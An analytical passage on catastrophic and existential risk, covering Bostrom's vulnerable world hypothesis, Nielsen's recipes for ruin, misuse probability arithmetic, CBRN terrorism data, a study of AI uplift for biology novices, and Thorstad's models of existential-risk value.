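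The arithmetic is correct, but the example offers too few options. It assumes that the antidote makes people safe forever, and it leaves out the option of waiting while they learn which ball is which. They would probably have time to learn this before a natural disaster struck, if large asteroid impacts are as rare as Sagan and Ostro estimated. The example does show that refusing also risks losing the future, but that is a poor reason to accept an even chance of extinction now.

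### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen's idea of a recipe for ruin is narrower than that of a vulnerable world, although he sometimes treats the two as the same. A world with no such recipes could still be devastated by an arms race or by its own emissions.

He uses a calculation to challenge the intuition that immense destruction has to be expensive. At about 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity with as much energy as a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000. The energy therefore doesn't explain why nuclear weapons are so expensive, and before the 1940s nobody could have known how hard the material for them would be to produce.

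One of his examples is an imaginary planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and a surface covered in grains of magnesium. A thin coating of magnesium oxide, left over from a time when the air held a little oxygen, protects each grain. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Then a chemist makes a small amount of oxygen and an intense spark. Some of the grains catch fire, and magnesium burns so hot that it can break down the carbon dioxide around it, which releases more oxygen. The fire spreads from grain to grain across the planet.

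Until they understood the chemistry, the inhabitants would have had every reason to think this impossible, and afterwards almost any of them could do it. Nielsen says he has made only basic checks, not the detailed calculations. If the chemistry works, the planet is a vulnerable world that obeys the same physical laws as ours. That would remove one reason for confidence about the Earth, but it would not be evidence that a similar danger exists here.

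The example also changed Nielsen's view of what determines whether recipes for ruin exist. He had first thought it was the laws of physics and a civilisation's level of technology, but he now thinks accidents of history matter too. A spark that would burn the magnesium planet does nothing on a beach, and whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on which antibodies people's immune systems can make.

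The absence of an easy catastrophe in Earth's long history is some evidence that none is possible, but chance may not have tried every way of causing one. People have used this evidence to argue against the possibility of ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. Nielsen accepts that the argument has some force, but points out that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance would try only a minute fraction of them. A person who understood water would not search at random. The argument is stronger when the same kind of event has already happened naturally many times. Cosmic rays, for example, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years with more energy than any particle accelerator can produce.

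Nielsen's alternative, the Friendly World Hypothesis, differs from a simple denial of Bostrom's hypothesis. A world with an even chance of devastation would not be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, because devastation would not be "extremely likely", but nobody would call it friendly. The two hypotheses can also both be true, since Bostrom's concerns devastation and Nielsen's concerns extinction. For example, it could be almost certain that technology will one day kill a billion people but never kill everyone.

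Nielsen asked people whether recipes for ruin were possible. He expected some to feel that they were and others that they were not, but he also found many who did not want to think about it. In practice, he says, these people choose the friendly world without having to argue for it.

By 2026 Nielsen had come to think we should ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than treat its vulnerability as true or false. He called the task of making it less vulnerable the "vulnerable world problem". The world's vulnerability changes as technology and institutions change. A city of wooden houses, for example, is more vulnerable to a match than a city with fire-resistant walls and a fire brigade.

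The number of possible technologies grows so quickly with their complexity that almost all of them will never be invented, and Nielsen argues that ideas and institutions influence which ones are. Bostrom's claim that continued research would eventually reach a black ball may therefore be wrong if that technology is complicated. This argument is less reassuring about recipes for ruin, which are simple by definition and so are among the technologies people are most likely to find.

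### Objections to the urn

In the simplest version of the urn, each draw is random and has no effect on the others. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that real inventions affect how dangerous other inventions are. A cheap and effective vaccine could make a deadly engineered disease manageable, and if the vaccine came first, the period of danger might never begin.

Bostrom largely agrees. He describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing, with one closing when people can afford a technology that keeps the damage within acceptable limits. He also suggests improvements to the urn metaphor. The balls could have textures that give a clue to their colour, and elastic bands could join some of them, so that pulling out one brings others with it. He would also replace the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors all grabbing at once.

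The essay goes further and argues that faster invention is safer, because it shortens the wait for an antidote. This would follow if every danger had an antidote that people could use in time. The essay claims that one almost certainly exists in each case, because there is at most one black ball for every 500 million white ones. But a huge number of harmless inventions may include none that protects against a particular danger, such as an easily made nuclear weapon. An antidote also has to reach nearly everyone before it works, whereas a weapon may need only one user. Bostrom allows that there may be no technology that protects against nuclear weapons, and if they had been easy to make, the world might have stayed vulnerable permanently.

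Another objection is that nobody needs to draw blindly. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that technology has a structure people can study in advance, because new machines depend on older ones and engineers develop them in steps they can explain. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, that would show the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He compares this to car repair. A modern car has tens of thousands of parts, but a good mechanic needs only a rough mental map of what the groups of parts do and which ones tend to fail.

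Critics may say that the space of possible technologies is too complicated to map. Ćirković answers with a list of things people wrongly called impossible, such as Orville Wright's claim that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris, and puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. This is too generous to his own proposal, because plenty of things that people called impossible have stayed impossible. A mechanic can also learn from thousands of finished cars, while nobody has seen a finished technology tree. *Enlightenment values* notes that if nuclear war killed billions, quantum mechanics would have turned out to be a black ball, though nobody would have predicted this when physicists were working out the theory.

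A good map would also be dangerous, because it would be as useful to a group like Aum Shinrikyo that wanted a black ball as to a government that wanted to avoid one. Nielsen has a similar worry about recipes for ruin, which he compares to demons in folk tales that people can summon just by saying their true names.

Partial maps avoid some of these problems. Even without a complete tree, we can see that cheaper uranium enrichment would make bombs easier to build. Ćirković presents his ideas as additions to Bostrom's, and they fit well with the textured balls.

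Ćirković also criticises treating the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation, as a fixed group. He uses the example of Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the residual. A novel cannot establish how large that fraction is, but the general point is sound because the number of such people depends partly on how societies treat them. Bostrom doubts that reducing the number would help much against the worst technologies, since a single remaining person might be enough.

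It is also very hard to test whether the urn contains a black ball. As *Enlightenment values* says, statistics cannot settle the question until people either draw one or empty the urn. A long record without a black ball is weaker evidence than it looks. If one invention in a million were a black ball, people would have a 37 per cent chance of making a million inventions without drawing one. The next million would then carry a 63 per cent chance of drawing at least one. The record is even weaker evidence about a ball that causes extinction, because anyone alive to examine it will find that no such ball has been drawn.

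The economist Robin Hanson responded to Bostrom's paper in 2018 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, by asking for evidence. Many people in technology were then warning that guns, poisons, germs and computer hacking were letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Hanson was sceptical and said he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

He added two supporting points. The writer Kevin Kelly had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could have 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies catastrophic risks, had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage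 that small actors can do.

This is good evidence against a steady rise so far, and people who call such a rise obvious should take it seriously. It is much weaker evidence against a sudden jump. In Bostrom's story, a graph of the damage one person could do would have been flat until Szilard's walk. The inhabitants of the magnesium planet would have had an even better record, with no fires at all. Hanson's evidence therefore bears mainly on whether the world has been growing more vulnerable, which is only part of Bostrom's question.

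Hanson also feared that policy built around very unlikely disasters would go wrong, just as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". For every extreme scenario that would justify more government, somebody can imagine another, such as a worldwide tyranny, that would justify less, and it may be very hard to weigh one against the other. He criticised Bostrom for looking for new advantages of stronger governance without looking equally hard for new disadvantages. Bostrom had said that he was leaving the disadvantages aside because they were already well known. Hanson suggested improving how governance works, so that people could have more of its benefits with fewer of its disadvantages.

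## How rare misuse becomes likely

Even if almost nobody would misuse a technology, misuse becomes likely once enough people have it. Suppose N people can each cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a chance q of doing so in a given year. The chance that a given person doesn't cause one that year is 1 − q. The chance that nobody does is (1 − q)^N, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

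Suppose each person with access to a technology has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe with it each year. If a million people have access, the chance of a catastrophe is about 9.5 per cent a year, and the chance of getting through 50 years without one is under 1 per cent. If a thousand people have access, the chance of a catastrophe over the same 50 years is about 0.5 per cent.

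| People with the power (N) | Chance of catastrophe in a year | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 99.3% |

When the yearly risk is small, it is approximately N times q, so doubling the number of people raises it about as much as doubling each person's chance. For a million people to pose the same risk as a thousand, q would have to fall a thousandfold, to one in ten billion.

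Any constant risk of catastrophe above zero makes one nearly certain if it lasts long enough, which is why premise 2 includes the word "eventually". But with a thousand people and the same q, the chance of a catastrophe would take about 6,900 years to reach one half, and neither q nor the number of people would stay constant for that long.

### Motive, competence, access and success

For deliberate misuse, q is the product of four factors. A person has to want to cause a catastrophe and decide to try (motive), know how to do it (competence), and obtain the materials and equipment (access). The attempt then has to work before anyone stops it (success).

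Suppose that one person in 100,000 tries in a given year, a tenth of those who try have the skill, half of the skilled can get what they need, and a fifth of their attempts work. Multiplying these invented numbers gives q, the yearly chance that any one person causes a catastrophe, as one in ten million. If an adviser then supplies the missing skill to everyone who tries, q rises to one in a million. In a population of a million, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 9.5 to 63 per cent, although nobody has become more malicious.

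A general-purpose technology is likely to raise competence most. It may make the necessary equipment cheap, or it may leave access unchanged, just as knowing physics doesn't help someone get fissile material. It can make success more or less likely, because the police can use new tools too. *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry*, a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots, found that the authorities often stopped them through searches and surveillance. A new tool may hardly affect motive, which depends much more on how people live and what they believe.

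### Sotos's model

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same arithmetic to suggest why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. He let E be the number of people, groups or states that could end their civilisation, and P the chance per year that a given one of them does. E includes only those with the skill, the materials and a means of delivery. P covers both deliberate and accidental destruction, from causes including hatred, folly and faulty design.

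Sotos assumed that E and P stay constant, that everyone acts independently and that the first use always ends civilisation. The chance of surviving y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey), which falls to one half after about 0.7/(E × P) years. He estimated that E is about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilisation to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, each leader's yearly chance of ending it could be at most 0.035 per cent.

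To see how far biotechnology might raise E, Sotos counted the people who published scientific papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers, and suggested that a few innovations could soon raise E to 10,000. If P were one in ten million, the risk would then reach 1 per cent in ten years and 50 per cent in about 700. If all 180,000 people with five or more papers had the means, it would reach 50 per cent in about 39 years.

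These authors might learn to use a civilisation-ending technique if one existed. Their number is not evidence that one does, and Sotos accepts that far fewer of them engineer organisms. His forecast of decades to centuries therefore applies only if something like a recipe for ruin exists.

Sotos's result also depends on his assumption that a single use ends everything. In an earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos extended, each of ten billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills half the population on average. People would release about a thousand of these agents in the first year, which could devastate civilisation almost at once. But extinction takes 8,000 years on average, presumably because each disaster leaves fewer people to cause the next.

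### People who do not act independently

Real people copy one another, join groups and respond to the same wars and crises. This makes the formula less accurate, but the risk can be much higher than the formula gives only if these influences raise q itself. With a million people and a q of one in ten million, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5 per cent if people act independently, and it cannot exceed 10 per cent however their actions are connected. If attacks tend to cluster, the chance of a year with none is higher. At the extreme, a million people who always acted together would amount to one actor, with a yearly chance of one in ten million.

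Over many years, uncertainty about facts common to everyone's situation matters much more. Suppose there is an even chance that an easy catastrophe is possible, and that q is two in ten million if it is and zero if it is not. The average q is still one in ten million, and the risk in the first year is still about 9 per cent. But the chance of surviving 50 years is just over 50 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent under the simple formula. The near-certain disaster in the table depends on assuming a known value of q, which nobody has.

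### How often people seek mass destruction

Nobody has counted the people who want to destroy civilisation, but the closest large dataset covers attempts by people outside governments, mostly for ideological reasons, to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, recorded 593 events between 1990 and 2024, including plots that the plotters abandoned or the authorities stopped. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, which killed at least 546 people, or about two each. The events have generally become rarer since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten.

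Most of these people had narrower aims than ending the world. At least 43 per cent of the attacks took place during an insurgency, where fighters usually want to rule a country and so need its people to survive. Few had a genuine weapon of mass destruction. START, the research consortium that keeps the data, explains that a harmful substance also needs an effective means of delivery, which generally gets harder to produce as the intended harm increases. NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, warned that changes in technology could change this dramatically.

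Binder also found that the attackers generally lacked significant skill with chemical or biological materials. But twelve individual criminals, none with an ideological aim, each used such materials to kill five or more people. They killed 203 people in total, and only one of the twelve is known to have had an advanced education. Murder on that scale evidently takes little training, though it is far below the 1.2 billion deaths in Bostrom's definition of devastation.

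Judging by the data, the wish to kill everybody seems very rare. Other motives could matter more if mass destruction became easier. In Bostrom's story of nuclear weapons that are easy to make, the people who destroy cities include extortionists, people seeking revenge for lost power or territory, and some who only want to see what would happen.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had the rare motive, and it had far more money and staff than a lone killer. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces the cult to a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could avert an apocalypse, and later that they alone would survive it. The cult then tried to cause one. It owned about two dozen properties in Japan, had offices in three other countries and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme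 had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

The cult's biological weapons apparently harmed nobody. In 1990 members released large amounts of what they hoped was a deadly toxin at several places, including an airport and the Japanese parliament, and the authorities didn't notice. One member reportedly fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness afterwards. Another attempt in 1993 also failed.

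Bleek thinks the members most likely never had a dangerous organism, and would probably have failed at later stages if they had. They lacked the practical knowledge that comes from handling living organisms in a laboratory. They were also easily distracted, and looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. Asahara eventually concluded that Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

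Nielsen describes the cult's chemical and biological efforts as "especially successful", which is fair only for the chemical ones. Its nerve gas attacks, including the one on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed and injured people but fell far short of what the cult wanted. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend as writing that police found enough of the gas to kill more than four million people, but he puts the number the cult killed in the dozens.

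The case is less reassuring about how long a group can keep trying. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. Police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. The members kept trying despite their failures. For a 2011 report from the think tank CNAS, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult. They compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless but some are loaded.

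Aum mainly lacked competence, which an expert adviser would supply. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence". The cult might still have failed with better advice, since it also struggled to use the materials it made. One very strange group is too little evidence to estimate how often similar groups would still fail with such advice.

### Whether AI helps novices

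*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, give untrained people practical laboratory skill. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and set them five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use AI as well. The AI group had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

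Only 4 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 people without it (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further with tasks they didn't finish. At 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group had got that far. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

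Novices may not have known enough to ask good questions or notice wrong answers. On one task, the models often gave incorrect technical advice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching someone.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The models date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

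The trial also did not test whether people could get access to a laboratory and materials. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did simplified tasks separately rather than as one project. The result for the internet group is rather worrying because five beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks without AI, and 6.6 per cent of a large population is a lot of people. Difficulty in getting a laboratory and supplies may therefore be a major reason q is small.

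### Motive without skill, and the bet between Rees and Pinker

*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an essay on behalf of both men, reports Pinker's argument that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and only a fraction of those have the knowledge, intelligence and discipline to engineer a disease. Pinker also argues that complex plots tend to fail through mishaps, defections and surveillance. Rees answers that one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

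Pinker's point means that the arithmetic should use the rate of competence among people who want to cause a catastrophe, which could be much lower than the rate in the general population. Nielsen agrees that people who have tried to bring about the apocalypse often suffered from serious mental illness and weren't especially competent. But some people learn a skill because they want to misuse it, and if a technology supplies the skill, its owner needs only the motive. Pinker's argument is therefore much stronger for the past than for a world where everyone has expert advisers.

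The two men also bet on the question. Rees first wrote about such dangers in 2002. He later predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months in a single event starting no later than the end of 2020. Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity. Rees had excluded natural pandemics, so after Covid-19 the result depended on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had jumped from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner, but he and Rees agreed to wait for better evidence.

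According to the science writer Matt Ridley, who favours the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory, Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 public health agencies had stated that a leak was more likely than not. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, explained that they had taken the criterion and deadline from the forecasting site Metaculus. With only weeks left and no such statement from any agency, he was already writing of "my winning the bet". He added that this would not settle the science, and told Ridley he put the chance of a leak at 60 per cent. Rees also thought the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin.

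The bet is a poor test of the forecast as a whole, because its rule awards the win to Pinker even though both men lean towards Rees's side. The part about terrorism is easier to judge. No known biological attack came anywhere near a million casualties by 2020, although Rees had expected thousands or even millions of people to have the capability by then. Either far fewer people had it, or those who did were extremely unlikely to use it.

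The wider record puts a rough limit on the risk. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe had been 9.5 per cent, the world would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of avoiding one during the 35 years from 1990 to 2024. It is therefore unlikely that there were already a million people with a q of one in ten million. But at 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would have been about 70 per cent, so the record is compatible with a risk that would make catastrophe more likely than not within 70 years.

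### Accidents and the unilateralist's curse

Accidents require no motive, so a few careful people can be as dangerous as many ordinary ones. If 500 laboratories each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 4.9 per cent a year. These figures are invented, but many hundreds of laboratories do study or modify dangerous pathogens, and leaks do happen. Rees and Sotos each give an example, neither of which threatened civilisation. Rees cites the escape of foot-and-mouth disease from a British laboratory in 2007, and Sotos cites an influenza pandemic in the late 1970s that he attributes to a strain preserved in a laboratory.

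People can also cause harm through careful decisions. Suppose 20 laboratories have made the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 95 per cent chance of judging this correctly, and will publish only if it believes publication would be beneficial. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent.

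When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for everyone, and that member is especially likely to have underestimated the danger. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. In Bostrom's story, for example, a physicist publishes the secret of the easy bomb because he thinks the ban is wrong, not because he wants to destroy anything.

Scientists have had disagreements of this kind over actual research. In 2011 two research groups made an influenza virus more dangerous to help prepare vaccines before similar changes occurred in nature. Many critics thought the risk of an escape or deliberate release outweighed this benefit. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had made an extinct virus in the laboratory, and some scientists argued that the team should not have published the findings, even if the experiment was justified.

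If the 20 imaginary laboratories could publish only when a majority agreed, the chance of publication would fall from 64 per cent to less than one in a billion. Real scientists in the same field share many assumptions, so their mistakes would overlap and a majority would be wrong more often than that.

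## When an irreversible loss outweighs lasting benefits

A risk of catastrophe matters more when survivors could rebuild less. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with a war that kills everyone. Both would be terrible, but he thought the second would be many times worse. *High risk, low reward* (2023), by the philosopher David Thorstad, explains why. Survivors of the first war could recover, though it would take centuries, whereas the second would leave nobody to rebuild and prevent all future generations from existing.

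People can repair some kinds of destruction much faster than that. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. The deaths were irreversible, but other people rebuilt both cities. In the discussion of David Mathers's *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell questioned this example because the cities might have kept growing without the bombs, so they could still be about ten years behind where they would have been.

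A collapse of civilisation is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether the survivors would recover. Suppose the future would otherwise be worth 100 centuries like this one, and recovery takes three centuries in which life is worth nothing. The collapse then destroys three centuries of value, compared with 100 for extinction. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the survivors never recover, the expected loss from the collapse rises to 12.7 centuries, 10 of which come from the chance of permanent failure.

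### A single gamble

Let V be the expected value of the future without some new technology. Suppose the technology would multiply that value by B but carries a one-time probability p of ending the future for good. Accepting it is worth (1 − p) × B × V and refusing it is worth V, so accepting is better whenever p is below 1 − 1/B.

In terms of expected value, a technology that doubled the value of the whole future would be worth almost a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and one that made the future ten times as good would be worth almost a 90 per cent chance. These figures already account for the permanence of extinction and everything it would destroy. Anyone who believes that a small chance of permanent loss outweighs large benefits therefore needs an argument beyond irreversibility.

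Part of the answer is that B is rarely large. If the future is worth 100 times as much as this century, a technology that doubles the value of this century and does nothing for later ones multiplies the value of the future by only 1.01, so the highest acceptable risk is just under 1 per cent. People who compare a technology's dangers with its benefits in their own lifetimes can easily overestimate B, because they are weighing a temporary gain against a permanent loss.

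Many people would also refuse gambles that the formula favours. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi of the research organisation Forethought describe a future in which a hundred billion people live happy, free and peaceful lives on a restored Earth. Suppose people could either have this future for certain or take a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better. The formula favours the gamble if the better future is more than a thousand times as good. MacAskill and Assadi report that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no future is good enough to justify the gamble. In their informal polls, most people also turned down a 50 per cent risk of death for a 50 per cent chance of an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, though a simple wish not to die may have affected the answers.

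One explanation is that value has an upper limit. If the ordinary future would already reach 90 per cent of the limit, no technology could multiply its value by more than about 1.11, and the highest acceptable risk would be 10 per cent. But with a limit, how much good a person could do today would depend on how much good already existed elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations, which seems irrelevant. A simpler explanation is that people are cautious and give the worst outcome more weight than an average does. They may also want to wait until they know p more accurately, and the formula does not include that option.

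Following the formula leads to stranger choices when people face the same gamble repeatedly. Suppose each of ten technologies has a 60 per cent chance of doubling the value of the future and a 40 per cent chance of killing everyone. Each gamble raises the expected value by a fifth, so people following the formula would take all ten. The expected value would then be about 6.2 times what it was, but the chance that anyone was still alive would be 0.6 per cent. All the expected value comes from the one case in 165 where people survive and the future is 1,024 times as good.

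### A risk that returns

A dangerous technology usually remains dangerous after its first century, because people keep the knowledge. Thorstad examines this with a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord. Each century of human life has the same value v, and each carries the same chance r of extinction. The chance of surviving n centuries is therefore (1 − r)^n. Multiplying each century's value by the chance of surviving it, and adding up all the centuries, gives

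V = v(1 − r)/r.

If the existential risk is 1 per cent in every century, the expected value of the future is that of 99 centuries. At 10 per cent it falls to 9 centuries, and at 20 per cent to 4. A technology that raises the risk from 1 to 10 per cent must therefore make every century 11 times as valuable to keep the future's expected value the same.

If the same extra risk applied only to the present century, a much smaller benefit would make up for it. People's chance of surviving the century would fall from 99 to 90 per cent, so the future would need to be only 10 per cent better. A recurring risk requires a larger benefit because people face the extra danger again every century.

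A recurring risk removes even more of the future's expected value when each century is worth more than the last. Suppose the second century from now is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Thorstad shows that the future is then worth v(1 − r)/r². Raising the risk from 1 to 10 per cent cuts this from 9,900v to 90v, so each century would have to become 110 times as valuable to make up for the loss. With growth, more of the value lies in distant centuries, which people are least likely to reach when the risk is high, so optimism about technology's long-run benefits is a reason to be more careful with it.

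### Whether later lives count for less

These sums give a happy life in the year 3000 the same weight as one today, provided that somebody is alive to live it. Economists usually give later benefits less weight. Let b be the benefit each year, ρ the discount rate and h the hazard rate, which is the chance per year of a catastrophe that ends all benefits. A benefit that arrives after t years then counts for b × e^(−(ρ + h)t), and adding up all the years gives

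V = b/(ρ + h).

The table shows what happens if a technology raises the hazard rate from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent a year.

| Discount rate (ρ) | Value at lower hazard | Value at higher hazard | Increase in b needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000b | 1,000b | 900% (tenfold) |
| 0.1% | 909b | 500b | 82% |
| 1% | 99b | 91b | 8.9% |
| 2% | 49.8b | 47.6b | 4.5% |

In every row the chance of lasting 1,000 years falls from 90 to 37 per cent. With no discounting, only a tenfold increase in benefits could offset this loss. With a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, a 4.5 per cent increase is enough, because benefits 1,000 years away count for about two-billionths of their undiscounted value. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous a technology is and how much it will help, yet reach opposite conclusions because they chose different discount rates.

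Some reasons for discounting are uncontroversial. For example, an extra pound probably does less good for a rich descendant than for a poor person now. But b measures welfare, so it already accounts for this. The dispute is about pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. Thorstad reports that this view is popular in some disciplines but that many philosophers find it hard to justify.

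Discounting future deaths at 2 per cent a year makes one death today count as much as about 20,000 deaths 500 years from now. By the same reasoning, somebody in 1526 could have thought it worth causing nearly 20,000 deaths in 2026 to save one neighbour. It seems hard to justify giving the people of 2026 so little weight only because they were born later.

However, philosophers who defend discounting are responding to a real problem. Without discounting, the interests of all future people might require those alive now to give up much of their wealth and to neglect poverty and racial injustice. Some philosophers have recently used pure time preference, or something close to it, to resist that conclusion. The problem seems a good reason to limit what people must sacrifice, but a poor reason to think that later lives matter less. Such a limit also wouldn't permit anyone to endanger later generations.

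Thorstad points out that people who expect a catastrophe have another reason to discount, since benefits are worthless if nobody survives to enjoy them. In the formula, h reduces the value of the future in the same way as ρ. But even a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century is equivalent to a discount rate of only about 0.22 per cent a year. At that rate, a benefit 1,000 years away would keep about 11 per cent of its weight. The risk of extinction can therefore justify some discounting, but far less than 2 per cent a year.

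### Why high risk can make safety less valuable

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues that a higher figure often makes reducing the risk less important, though most people would assume it makes it more important.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in every century, and somebody halves it for this century only. The chance of surviving the century rises by 10 percentage points. Survivors gain this century, worth v, and a future worth 4v, or 5v in total. The improvement is therefore worth a tenth of 5v, which is half the value of a century. If the risk is 2 per cent in every century, halving it for this century raises the chance of survival by only one percentage point, but survivors gain 50v, so the improvement is still worth half the value of a century.

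Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, whatever the initial risk. Even eliminating the risk this century is worth only v, the value of one century, because the danger returns in the next. A reduction of one percentage point is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2 per cent (0.5v) as when it is 20 per cent (0.05v). Thorstad concludes that reducing existential risk may be valuable without being overwhelmingly more important than reducing poverty.

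Lasting reductions in risk help less than one might expect if the remaining risk is still high. One reader of *Summary* (Harris, 2023), which explains the paper for general readers, calculated that an invention that permanently halved a 20 per cent risk would raise the value of the future from 4v to 9v. Thorstad calculates that cutting the same risk by 90 per cent in every century would add 45v. These gains are large, but much smaller than the figures people have in mind when they imagine humanity lasting for millions of years.

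The same arithmetic applies to a technology that adds risk. Ten percentage points of extra risk in this century alone would cost half a century of value in a world where the risk is already 20 per cent, but ten centuries in a world where it is 1 per cent. This is rather uncomfortable for people who emphasise existing dangers, since it implies that a civilisation likely to end soon anyway has less to lose by gambling, which weakens the case for caution.

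### A time of perils

Thorstad's result depends on the danger staying high. Carl Sagan thought technical civilisations might pass through a "time of perils", in which they gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it. If the danger is temporary, surviving this century could lead to a long and safe future.

Thorstad tests this by supposing that the risk is 20 per cent a century for a limited period and then falls to a much lower level. The table shows the value he calculates for cutting this century's risk by a tenth. That cut would be worth 0.1v if the risk stayed at 20 per cent in all later centuries.

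| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The value is very high only if the dangerous period is short and the period after it is very safe. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, the person should spend a great deal on staying alive, because a long life may follow. If it lasts for a year, the person has practically no hope of surviving and would do better to enjoy the time left.

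Sagan hoped that people would become wiser. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would happen or why it would reduce the danger so much. If wisdom meant that all countries acted together, a united world would care about at most twenty times as many people as some countries do now, because those countries contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people. Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall much further than this increase could explain.

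Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they gain less from buying more things and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so a sensible society moves workers and research into safety. In his economic model, the risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but notes that the danger in the model comes from consumption. The risk of bioterrorism depends on what people know how to do, and would not fall just because they bought less. Each country would also prefer to let others pay for safety, so the world may spend much less on it than is sensible.

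Some people hope that settling other planets would protect humanity. It would help against asteroids, but Ord estimates the natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Thorstad doubts that a few settlements in the solar system would do much against the larger, human-made dangers. Anyone able to make a disease that killed everyone on Earth could probably get it to Mars too.

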